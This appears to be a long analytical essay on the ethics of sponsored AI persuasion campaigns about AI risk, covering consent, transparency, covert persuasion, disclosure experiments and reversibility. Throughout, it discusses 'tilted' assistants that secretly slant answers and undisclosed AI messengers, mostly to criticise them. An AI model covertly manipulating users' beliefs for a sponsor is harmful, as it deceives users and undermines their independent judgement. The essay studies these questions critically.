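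Catastrophic risk does weaken people's claim to be left alone. Airlines make passengers sit through a safety briefing, and courts make jurors hear both sides, but neither requires anyone to believe what they hear. A government with good evidence that someone had released an engineered pathogen could reasonably interrupt every broadcast and every chatbot with a labelled warning, which people would have no right to avoid but would still have the right to judge for themselves.

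### Permission in advance

Before an emergency, a public might approve methods that nobody could agree to during one. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Some psychiatric patients similarly ask doctors to treat them in a future crisis even if they refuse at the time. Voters or legislators could also approve emergency persuasion in advance. The American ban on propaganda already exempts campaigns that Congress has authorised.

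Ulysses had asked to be tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens' song. The ropes stopped him from following the song but did not stop him from wanting to. His example is a better argument for agreeing in advance to a restriction, such as a limit on training AI systems that takes effect when a particular warning sign appears, than for agreeing to a change of belief.

A mandate that simply allowed the government to "use AI to protect the public in an emergency" would be like Ulysses telling the crew to do whatever they thought best with him. To give people something definite to accept or reject, it would have to specify:

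- the danger, the evidence that triggers the campaign, and who outside the sponsor must confirm it
- who may run the campaign, and on what question
- the permitted methods, and those it rules out, such as invented identities
- an end date that only a new vote can extend
- when the sponsor must tell people what it did
- a ban on using the campaign to influence elections or votes on the mandate itself

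Even a careful mandate for emergency persuasion may not justify persuading the people who voted against it. Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, restrained only himself. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the political theorist Jon Elster came to doubt that societies bind themselves as individuals do, because constitutions often let some people bind others. If 55% of voters approve emergency persuasion, the other 45% have not agreed to be subjected to it.

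Majorities impose taxes on people who voted against those taxes, so being outvoted is not always grounds for complaint. But a taxpayer who loses the vote keeps her opinions and can campaign for repeal. An emergency persuasion campaign may change the opinions that would have led its opponents to seek repeal. Barring the sponsor from defending the mandate helps only partly, since people who come to fear the danger will probably favour the mandate too.

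Letting objectors opt out would address more of their complaint. Nobody has to visit the labelled adviser, and a developer could add a setting that keeps campaign material out of its assistant. The undisclosed messengers could not offer an opt-out, because everyone who watches an influencer's video sees the campaign material in it.

### Whether people accept AI outreach

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* suggests how the public might receive such a campaign. In February and March 2026, 1,800 people in Britain and 1,800 in the United States named an issue they cared about, then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to contact them. The description randomly varied whether the campaign aimed to inform or persuade, and whether it would use a person or a chatbot. Respondents rated the campaign on seven-point scales.

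| Rating | Effect of persuading rather than informing (US / UK) | Effect of using AI rather than a person (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Threat to freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Poor opinion of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 |

Using AI reduced the acceptability of outreach about as much as trying to persuade people did. Persuasion seemed a much greater threat to people's freedom, while AI did more damage to the organisation's reputation. Yet using AI made no measurable difference to whether people would take part. An agency could therefore see many people using an adviser labelled as AI and wrongly conclude that the public approved of it.

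Calling the chatbot informational would not avoid the problem. In Britain, the use of AI lowered several ratings more when the campaign was meant only to inform, perhaps because people objected less to that kind of outreach to begin with.

These respondents judged a description rather than an actual conversation, and the campaign always opposed them on something they cared about. Nobody asked them about an emergency or a voter mandate, either of which might have made them more tolerant.

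People who saw AI as risky objected more strongly to its use and thought worse of the organisation behind it. This is a problem for a campaign about the dangers of AI, because the people it convinces may be the most likely to resent its use of AI.

Compared with other respondents, Britons who usually avoid political conversations were more willing to talk to a chatbot relative to a human campaigner, and saw the chatbot as less of a threat. They may find it easier to accept a chatbot they can consult in private and close at any time than a canvasser at the door.

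## Transparency

The sponsor of an AI campaign can disclose four things: that an AI is speaking, who is paying, how the method works, and what the campaign is really for. Disclosing one does not disclose the others. In the test cases, the audience knows the following:

| | An AI is speaking | Who pays | How the method works | The real aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled adviser | Yes | Yes | Only if the agency explains it | Yes |
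| Tilted assistant | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Undisclosed messengers | No | No | No | Partly |
| Foreign campaign | No | No | No | Partly |

Users of the tilted assistant know which company runs it, but not that the company is campaigning. A streamer's followers can see that a video favours the treaty, but not that it is part of a planned effort to get the treaty ratified. A law that required only AI labels might therefore change the streamer's video, but it would not affect the tilted assistant.

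### The publicity condition

The publicity condition requires that policymakers be able to openly state and defend a policy to the people it affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) examines an early version from Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). For Kant, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. Suppose a large state plans to absorb any small neighbour that divides its territory. If it announced this principle, the small states would unite against it and the plan would fail, so Kant calls the principle unjust.

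Kant's test can only show that a principle is unjust, because a ruler with overwhelming power can announce almost anything, just or unjust, without risking failure. Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010) describes a stricter version from the American philosopher John Rawls, in which people must be able to know the rules, accept them, teach them and use them to justify their behaviour to each other. A tyrant's rules would be unlikely to meet this standard, however much power he had.

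Thaler and Sunstein apply Rawls's publicity principle to nudges, under which a government should not choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. They argue that exposure of such a policy would embarrass the government or worse, and that a government that hides its reasons fails to respect citizens and treats them as "tools for its own manipulation".

A sponsor can often pass such a test by describing its policy vaguely. Police who cannot usefully announce the date of a raid can still announce that they keep such dates secret. The encyclopedia discusses a harder case from the legal philosopher David Luban, in which courts really aim to keep the peace, but people obey them more readily because they think the aim is justice. The courts could not announce this without spoiling the effect, but they could announce a more general principle, that officials may pursue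 one legitimate goal while letting people believe they are pursuing another. Kant does not say how general the principle should be, so the test's result can depend on who drafts the principle.

Luban offers a partial solution. If publicity would defeat a policy, this counts against the policy only when the people who would defeat it have good moral grounds. A surprise police raid passes this test because smugglers have no fair complaint about it, but an assistant that gives a slanted answer to someone who asked for a balanced summary fails, because that person does have a fair complaint.

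### Announcing a method and revealing each use

Thaler and Sunstein would not let a government use subliminal images, which flash by too quickly for viewers to notice, even if it announced the practice. They object that nobody could monitor it. Bovens explains how this differs from a cafeteria nudge by distinguishing two kinds of transparency. A government that says it uses a certain psychological technique is transparent about the type of intervention. It is transparent about each instance, or "token", only if people can tell when the technique is acting on them.

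Bovens thinks a nudge is transparent enough if a watchful person could notice it, work out its purpose and complain. A cafeteria that arranges its food to encourage people to choose fruit need not put up a sign saying so, which might spoil the effect because these techniques "work best in the dark". His requirement protects people who voted against nudging and lets citizens check whether the government has exceeded its mandate. If they authorised subliminal images, they could not make that check, and the government could insert advertisements for itself before an election.

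An announcement would not be enough for the tilted assistant to meet this standard, because users cannot see the answer an unadjusted model would have given. The labelled adviser does better, though its users still cannot see which facts it left out. The agency could publish the chatbot's instructions and link each reply to the main objections, so that a watchful user could check its replies without special equipment.

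Transparency is not the only thing that matters. In *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, Pelle Guldborg Hansen and Andreas Maaløe Jespersen argue that a nudge can satisfy Rawls's publicity principle and still be unacceptable. In *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, De Marco and Douglas argue that people can be able to resist a nudge without noticing it. A customer who dislikes apples will walk past them without wondering why they are at eye level, and a firm opponent of the treaty may be unmoved by a slant they never notice. But undecided users, whom a sponsor most wants to reach, have no firm view to protect them.

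### The case for secrecy

A sponsor can have unselfish reasons for secrecy. People may reject sound evidence because it comes from an agency or a foreign government they distrust. Openly making an exception to the rule against deception may also encourage others to make exceptions for worse causes.

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick gave the classic defence of this second reason in *The Methods of Ethics*. Some acts do harm only if many people copy them, just as a bridge that may break under a marching army can be safe for one traveller. Sidgwick concluded that an act could be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly. He added that believers in this doctrine should keep it fairly secret too, since most people would apply it badly.

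Suppose an official can stop a pandemic and save 100,000 lives by telling one lie that nobody will ever discover. If people did discover it, other officials would tell similar lies for bad reasons, and 200,000 people would die. Judged by its consequences, the lie is right only if it stays secret. Anyone who insists on publicity must tell the official to let 100,000 people die rather than break a rule, even though nobody would find out that it had been broken.

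De Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), defend Sidgwick's conclusion, which they think follows from consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right. *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (Eggleston, 2013) argues that the usual arguments for imposing the condition on moral theories fail. Hooker, whose theory De Lazari-Radek and Singer had attacked, defends the condition in reply. A rule that lets officials lie whenever they are sure of not being caught would be hard to teach to officials, or to justify to the people they lie to.

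### Improving people without telling them

The boldest use of secrecy against catastrophe comes from the bioethicist Parker Crutchfield. Crutchfield (2019), in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, builds on an argument by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu:

1. As human abilities and technology improve, a few people could cause "ultimate harm", which would wipe out humanity or make life not worth living.
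2. Preventing this requires moral bioenhancement, a biological treatment that improves people's moral behaviour, such as a drug that increases empathy.
3. The cost of ultimate harm is so high that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory for everyone, because one untreated person might cause it.
4. Since the treatment protects a whole population, public health ethics should govern it.
5. By the standards of public health ethics, a secret programme is better than an open one.

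Persson and Savulescu supply the first three steps, and Crutchfield adds the last two. Crutchfield imagines doctors giving children the treatment along with their vaccines. In the open version, the treatment goes on the children's medical records, while in the secret version only a few people know it exists.

Crutchfield argues that fewer people would escape the treatment if it were secret, so secrecy would make it more likely to prevent disaster. Secrecy would also restrict liberty less, because nobody would have to fine or imprison people who refused, and it would be fairer, because the rich could not pay their way out. It could also protect autonomy, since people might regard their new desires as foreign if they knew about the treatment but could embrace them as their own if they didn't. Crutchfield concedes that secrecy does worse on transparency and solidarity, and that exposure could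 damage trust enough to destabilise a government. But ultimate harm would destabilise society too, and Crutchfield considers the dishonesty "a little white lie" by comparison.

Crutchfield's 2019 argument is that if the treatment is compulsory, it should be covert. Crutchfield accepts that this "cuts both ways", since a reader who finds secret treatment intolerable can conclude that the treatment should not be compulsory. In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), Crutchfield drops the condition and argues that the treatment should be both compulsory and covert.

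In *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, Alexander Zambrano doubts that the treatment is a public health matter and argues that Crutchfield overlooks two reasons why an open programme respects autonomy more. Crutchfield rejects both criticisms in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019). Crutchfield's claim about liberty is especially hard to accept. By the same reasoning, a government that secretly opened everyone's post would restrict liberty less than one that admitted it, because nobody would know to object, so nobody would need to be punished.

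Crutchfield also treats transparency as one value to weigh against others. But Crutchfield uses the framework of Childress and colleagues, which makes public justification a condition for overriding such values. The framework allows rare, temporary exceptions, but a programme that must stay secret for ever cannot be one of them.

The argument would not apply well to persuasion even if it worked for a drug. An open compulsory drug programme needs penalties, but the labelled adviser does not, because anyone may close the chat window. Crutchfield also accepts that an open programme would be preferable if it were considerably more likely to work, and open persuasion has worked better in the experiments so far.

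### Government House and its critics

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. The phrase suggests a small elite that rules by principles it does not share with its subjects. Sidgwick invites the comparison by contrasting the "enlightened few" with "the vulgar", and he admits that his paradoxes would vanish in a society entirely of enlightened utilitarians.

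A defender can reply that an unpleasant comparison does not refute the arithmetic of the pandemic lie, but the arithmetic is sound only if the official is right about the danger, the cure and the chance of discovery. A real official has to judge all three and may benefit from a particular answer. Sidgwick wrote that when a profession relaxes an ordinary moral rule for itself, the reason usually turns out to be "the convenience of individuals" and not the good of the community.

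The chance that a covert campaign will be discovered is easy to underestimate. If 50 people know about it and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in any year, the chance that it comes out within three years is about 78%. A developer might need only five people to bias an AI assistant's answers, which would cut the three-year risk to about 14%. But a treaty may have to last for decades, and over 30 years the risk with five insiders is again about 78%. If the campaign were exposed, opponents could say that the sponsor had won ratification by fraud, and people might also distrust honest warnings, as they did after wartime propaganda was exposed.

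Defending secrecy in principle can also reduce trust, even when no deception has been proven. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Bryan Caplan notes that Singer came to recommend giving about 10% of income to charity, less than his earlier arguments seemed to require. Caplan suspects Singer of understating utilitarianism's demands to avoid alienating people, and cites the 2010 paper as support. The suspicion may be unfair, since a modest target could raise more money. But a sponsor known to accept secret exceptions would also struggle to dispel suspicion, because it would deny hiding anything whether or not the denial was true.

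Secrecy also excludes outside critics who might find a mistake in the sponsor's diagnosis. Suppose the sponsor's staff have a 50% chance of missing a serious error. If ten outside critics each had an independent 20% chance of spotting it, the chance that everyone missed it would fall to about 5%. Real critics often share the same blind spots, so the improvement would be smaller, but a covert sponsor loses nearly all of it.

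Confidential review by a few judges or legislators would recover some of this protection, and it is a reasonable way to handle details that nobody should publish, such as how to make a pathogen. American agencies may also refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. According to the encyclopedia, this is compatible with publicity if people can debate the grounds for refusal and procedures exist to check how agencies use them. A covert campaign is harder to review confidentially, because the reviewers see mainly what the sponsor shows them and the voters it targets cannot respond.

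A source that people distrust can give its evidence to independent scientists instead of hiding its role. If they find the evidence convincing, they can publish it under their own names and say where it came from.

A secret act might still be right, and Sidgwick's discussion of rebellion suggests how a society could live with that possibility. People commonly think that rebellion is sometimes justified, but also that governments should always resist it and punish the leaders if it fails, because otherwise people would rebel without sufficient reason. Similarly, someone who believes that one covert campaign in a thousand might be right can still support a law that forbids them all.

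### True reasons and real aims

A campaign can be open about its sponsor and make only true statements while leaving out why the sponsor cares. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strategy that raises this problem. It calls for more public pressure to reduce AI risks, including extinction, but argues that talk of extinction has not mobilised people.

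A study in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

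The test compared messages with each other, so it does not show how many people any message would persuade to act. Each theme was also represented by only three messages, so one badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with political action, so the winning theme might not bring many of them to a protest.

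Trippenbach and colleagues would start with harms people already worry about and use the resulting "policy demand" to win wider rules. Outrage over suicides linked to chatbots, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. The same rules and institutions could later help control catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that this might not happen, and that politicians might stop at parental controls.

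Choosing a reason that suits the listener is not dishonest. Someone who wants a lower speed limit to reduce noise may talk to parents about road safety, and both reasons can be true. Broad political movements depend on this, and Trippenbach and colleagues point out that clean air, wildlife and energy security became a single environmental cause. They also published their strategy and want campaigners to link everyday harms openly to the need for wider rules. But a parent who sees an advertisement about chatbots and children is unlikely to have read the paper. A particular advertisement may therefore not be transparent, even though the strategy is, in Bovens's terms, transparent as a type.

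Concealing a campaign's main aim becomes serious when the sponsor and the listener would disagree about what counts as success. If age limits stopped chatbots from harming children, many parents would be satisfied, but campaigners mainly concerned about extinction would regard the limits as a shallow fix and keep pushing. A parent who joined them for the sake of children would then be supporting an aim that nobody had mentioned.

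Whether a campaign about children's safety is transparent also depends on the policy it promotes. Independent audits might protect teenagers as well as reduce catastrophic risks, so parents would get something they had asked for. A treaty banning the training of larger models would do little about the chatbots children already use. A campaign that used children's safety to win votes for that treaty would be concealing its real reason, even if everything it said about children were true.

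A sponsor could avoid most of the problem by adding a sentence such as "We also fear losing control of advanced AI, and this treaty is mainly about that." The sponsor could then see how much support remained, as with the omitted facts discussed earlier.

A vivid story can also give a false impression of the danger, even if it is true, unless the campaign says how often such events happen. Trippenbach and colleagues note that a memorable tragedy leads people to think such events are more common than they are, but still consider such stories useful "regardless of how common they may be".

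### Whether disclosure protects people

Knowing that an AI wrote a message seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues describe a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author.

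The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone in the AI-label group believed the label, but their increase in support differed by only 0.11 points from that of readers who saw no label. The margin of error makes it unlikely that the label reduced persuasion by more than about 1.7 points. Older readers, however, responded less to a message labelled as AI than to one labelled as human.

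The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI, and the team deliberately chose issues on which few people have firm views. The messages were also factual. A label might matter more for an emotional personal story, because readers would learn that nobody had lived through it.

Warnings seem to do more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with chatbots that were trying to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that operators can prompt such systems to persuade or manipulate, and that the systems may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's views by an estimated 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. The average reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the chatbots'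 effect without a warning varied widely between topics.

In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This had no significant effect beyond that of the general warning, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole.

The two studies can't be compared directly, because one used written messages and the other, two years later, used conversations with newer models. Still, the difference in their results makes sense, because people who learn only who wrote an argument have little reason to doubt it if it looks sound, while those warned about selective information know what to watch for.

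If labeling a chatbot as AI hardly weakens its persuasive effect, a sponsor cannot refuse to label it on the ground that honesty would ruin the campaign. The label is also not a sufficient safeguard, because it gives the audience little protection. People are still entitled to know what they are talking to, even if knowing does not affect whether they are persuaded.

If a warning halved the labelled adviser's effect, the earlier estimate of a 1% shift in the national vote would fall to about 0.5%. The agency had no right to some of that lost influence, because it depended on users mistaking chosen facts for a fair sample. But a warning that mentions manipulation might also make people doubt accurate evidence. Orchinik and Rand call for research on how to weaken manipulative AI while preserving the benefits of accurate AI. Until that research exists, an agency could use a narrower notice,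 telling users that the adviser picks facts in favour of the treaty and where to find the case against it.

Since the general warning worked about as well as the specific one, schools, broadcasters or regulators could warn people about covert campaigns without knowing who was running them. That would offer some protection against a tilted assistant even if its developer didn't disclose the tilt. But people in the experiments read the warning right before a single conversation. Someone who uses an assistant every day may have forgotten it by the time the treaty comes up.

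## Reversibility

A warning can help people before a conversation, but it does little for someone a campaign has already persuaded of a mistaken view. A sponsor may discover years later that it overestimated the danger or backed the wrong treaty. Whether a society can then reverse course depends on whether people can revise the belief, legislators can repeal the policy, and anyone can still notice the mistake. Noticing it takes independent researchers, critics with an audience, and citizens who can follow an argument.

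The means of noticing errors matter most for reversibility, because people don't revise a belief or repeal a law they still think is right. A country with no critics left will probably keep renewing a bad treaty even if it votes on renewal every year, while one that still has critics may eventually renegotiate a treaty that has no exit clause. Noticing an error is not always enough to undo its effects quickly. If a mistaken treaty closes a country's vaccine laboratories, rebuilding them could take a decade after everyone agrees the treaty was wrong.

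### What an open choice is worth

Option value is the worth of being able to change a decision after learning more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a form of it in 1974, for natural environments that developers can permanently destroy.

Suppose a sponsor thinks there is a 60% chance that its diagnosis is right, and will learn the truth in a year. If the diagnosis is right, the treaty brings a benefit of 100. If it is wrong, the treaty does 20 in harm in its first year, through delayed medicines and lost work, and another 100 if it stays in force. Waiting a year avoids any harm from a mistaken treaty but loses an amount c of the benefit of a good one.

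| | Diagnosis right (60%) | Diagnosis wrong (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent treaty now | 100 | −120 | 12 |
| Repealable treaty now | 100 | −20 | 52 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 100 − c | 0 | 60 − 0.6c |

The power to repeal raises the treaty's average value from 12 to 52, so the sponsor should give up as much as 40 to keep it, for example by accepting a slower campaign. But this assumes that someone will notice the mistake. If the chance of that is one in two, the power to repeal is worth 20. If there is no chance, it is worth nothing, even if the treaty has an exit clause.

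An exit clause makes a treaty less beneficial, because a rival that may leave next year is harder to trust. In this example, the clause is still worth having unless it removes more than two thirds of the treaty's benefit.

Waiting is better than the repealable treaty only if c, the loss from delay, is below about 13, and better than the permanent treaty only if c is below 80. When the danger is steady from year to year, a year's delay may lose only a few points. When a laboratory is about to pass a point of no return, c approaches 100 and the loss from delay exceeds the value of keeping the option open, but the repealable treaty is still better than the permanent one.

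### How long AI persuasion lasts

Most of AI's effect on political opinions seems to fade within a year. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* were asked to rate their attitudes again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The follow-up was not preregistered, but it covers a much longer period than earlier studies did.

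More of the effect remains after shorter periods. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, about 60% of the effect of the chatbot's hidden slant in favour of social media remained after three weeks.

A treaty can stay in force after public support for it fades. In the earlier example, a campaign raised support from 46% to 52%. If that gain faded as the AI's effect did, support would be back to about 47% ten months later, but the treaty would still be in force. A sponsor could exploit this by campaigning just before the vote. The sponsor might then have to keep campaigning to protect the treaty from repeal, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that effects accumulated over eight weeks of covert steering, though their users encountered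 few arguments.

Changes in moral judgement may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency on acts rated above the midpoint and for strictness on those rated below it. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the harsh ratings had fallen from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. The drop from 7.0 to 6.8 was not statistically significant, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening.

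The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, so some of this movement could be the ordinary tendency of extreme ratings to become less extreme when people rate something again. Teng and colleagues report checks that ruled this out. They also infer that participants did not notice the influence, from the indirect evidence that participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one.

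Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, found a similar persistence among 124 people who discussed 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot. The chatbot reasoned from fixed moral rules with some participants and from overall consequences with others. Two weeks later, the groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations in how far they favoured rules, down from 0.90, and by 0.73 in how far they favoured consequences, down from 0.98. Participants were answering the same dilemmas again, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

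Two weeks is too short to show that moral changes outlast political ones. If moral changes do last longer, they are more serious, because people use their values to judge whether something was a mistake. A person persuaded by a campaign to care less about liberty will see little to correct in a treaty that restricts it.

### Correcting a mistaken belief

People can often recover from AI persuasion if someone corrects them quickly and in detail. The best evidence is in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an expanded report of the conspiracy experiments described earlier. An AI first raised participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points. Participants then read that the AI might have used false information, confirmed that they understood, and talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript and rebutted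 each false claim. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly six points below where it had started.

When an AI had argued against a theory, a similar follow-up conversation left that effect in place, so the correction did not simply favour whoever spoke last. But the researchers measured the results in the same session, so they do not show whether the correction lasted. The correction also relied on having false claims to rebut. A model told to use only accurate claims still raised belief by 4.6 points, mostly with true statements. To undo that effect, or the tilted assistant's, a corrector would have to supply what the AI had left out.

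Older research is less encouraging. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the standard experiment, in which people read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and then read that the liquids did not cause it. When researchers later ask what could have caused the explosions, people still tend to mention the liquids, even though they remember the details of the report. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

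Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies and found that misinformation had only a small influence, on average, after it was corrected. Corrections worked less well when the false claim had come from a credible source, when people had heard it many times, and when the correction came late. A national campaign that proved wrong after several years would have all these disadvantages. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, so a sponsor should admit its own mistakes, although the followers of an undisclosed messenger would not know that the sponsor was the source.

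A correction can work and still leave people misinformed. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, put the average effect of correcting scientific misinformation at 0.39 standard deviations. In an earlier review, they had combined that effect with a measure of how much misinformation survives, and the resulting score was not clearly different from zero. Critics objected that the combined score made corrections look useless. A sponsor needs to know both how much a correction reduces a false belief and how much of that belief remains.

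How well a correction reverses the effect of misinformation depends a great deal on its form. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (Clayton, Porter and colleagues, 2024) found that misinformation raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points. Among people who then read the standard notice that researchers give at the end of a study, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than in a comparison group. An immediate fact-check, together with a box in which participants affirmed that they had seen false information, worked much better. The AI correction of conspiracy beliefs had the same features, which may explain why it worked so well.

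The effects of detailed corrections can last at least a few days. In *Unringing the bell*, 52% of participants believed in an invented event before researchers told them the truth, and 8% still believed in it three days later. *Debriefing works* reports that belief in fake news stories was still lower a week after a detailed explanation. But in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, belief in false headlines rose again after the correction, though not to the level for uncorrected headlines.

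Alarming claims may have a more lasting effect on attitudes, even after they are corrected. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* found that corrections reduced the effects of positive and negative misinformation equally. But the negative claims had changed attitudes more to begin with, so some of their effect remained.

A correction may also need to cover beliefs the campaign never mentioned. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that arguing people into one conspiracy theory also raised their belief in others. Evidence on how long such side effects last is mixed. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) used an AI to argue against conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. When a second attempt followed two months later, people who had talked to the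 AI were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden. A similar test after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025 found no significant effect on beliefs about a later church shooting.

### Persuading people back

A sponsor that discovers its campaign was mistaken could use the same AI to argue people out of the belief the campaign promoted. This can look like a second intrusion, because the sponsor would again be deciding in advance what people should believe. Suppose a campaign moved someone's support for a treaty from 40 to 55 on a 100-point scale, and they have since read good evidence that justifies 50. Moving them back to 40 would undo some of their own thinking along with the campaign's influence.

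But leaving people misled would be worse. A company that has sold faulty brakes has to contact its customers, even those who would prefer not to hear from it again. The sponsor likewise should tell people what it did and which facts it left out, and accept whatever they then conclude. The aim is to restore their judgement. Quietly biasing an assistant in the opposite direction would be a second intrusion, even if average opinion returned to where it began.

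The most effective correction tested so far also required the transcript of each conversation. An agency that kept millions of political conversations in case they needed correcting would hold a dangerous record of citizens' views. It could instead let users save their own transcripts and take them to an independent corrector, though many would not do so.

### Mistakes that become permanent

Opinions probably drift back after a campaign partly because people keep hearing other views. A much more persuasive AI could remove that protection even if its goals were good. Many of the questions behind a treaty, such as how much liberty to give up for safety, can't be settled by experiment or proof. If developers reward a model for arguments that expert judges find convincing, it will become better at convincing experts, whether or not it is right more often. It might eventually persuade the people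 who would otherwise have caught its mistakes.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a more gradual route, in which language models learn beliefs from what people write and repeat them to users, whose writing then helps train the next models. The paper calls the result lock-in, where a set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent, and predicts that this loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs. As evidence, it reports sudden and lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT models. These drops do not show that the surviving beliefs are false, since people also come to agree when they learn something.

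AI could also weaken people's ability to spot errors for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tracked 67 people as they judged whether news items were real over a month. Talking to an AI improved their accuracy by 21% at the time, but their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. The study was small, and the items changed between sessions, so the later items may have been harder, which could explain some of the decline. The AI was also meant to persuade people of the right answer, and a different kind of conversation may have the opposite effect. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation designed to encourage reflection raised people's intellectual humility, and the gain had not faded two weeks later.

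Extinction is even less reversible than the lock-in of a mistaken view, because a society that survives may still produce a dissenter in 200 years. That is a good reason to accept some risk of error, but a permanent mistake could itself be an existential catastrophe.

If both dangers are real, irreversibility is a reason both for and against an overwhelming campaign, and the sponsor has to estimate how much each method would change each risk. Suppose an overwhelming campaign would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raise the risk of a permanent mistake, half as bad as extinction, by two. The benefit and harm would cancel out, so an open campaign that cut the risk of extinction by only 0.6 points and left the other risk unchanged would be better. The overwhelming campaign makes sense only if weaker methods would achieve very little, and the sponsor's estimates would need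 to be reliable, for the reasons given in the argument from catastrophe.

Preventing extinction is valuable partly because it lets later generations discover the mistakes of earlier ones. A campaign that took away that ability would still save lives, but it would lose much of the future it was meant to protect. A pause in AI development usually preserves the ability to correct mistakes, because states can resume building later but may be unable to recall a system that has escaped their control. This is a reason to support the treaty, but it does not justify using irreversible methods to win votes for it.

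### Building in a way back

An end date puts the burden of winning renewal on whoever wants to continue. The American ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress had limited it to ten years and did not renew it. But Congress repeatedly extended surveillance powers from the Patriot Act of 2001, and other emergency powers have lasted for decades. An end date is especially weak if the campaign can influence the vote on renewal, so a quiet period before the vote would help. Going by the experiments above, about 40% of a campaign's effect might remain after a month of silence, and about 15% after ten months. The quiet period would fail if the danger were too urgent to pause the campaign, or if the sponsor's allies kept campaigning.

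Public funding for the opposing case would help critics keep operating. Britain offers the lead campaign on each side of a referendum a grant of up to £600,000, though in 2016 the government spent about fifteen times as much on a single leaflet supporting EU membership. A sponsor could undermine the scheme by choosing weak critics, so an independent body should select them. Even capable critics may struggle to find an audience, and equal funding, like equal airtime, can mislead people when the evidence is one-sided.

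The agency should also publish a summary of how many conversations it held, which arguments it used with which groups, and how many claims proved false. This summary can conceal a small group that heard mostly falsehoods. Publishing transcripts would give a fuller record but could expose personal data. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* does not share most of its transcripts, which often contain such data, because the UK AI Security Institute does not allow it. Transcripts marked with how far each person's opinion moved could also help others train persuasive models. An auditor could read a confidential sample instead, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

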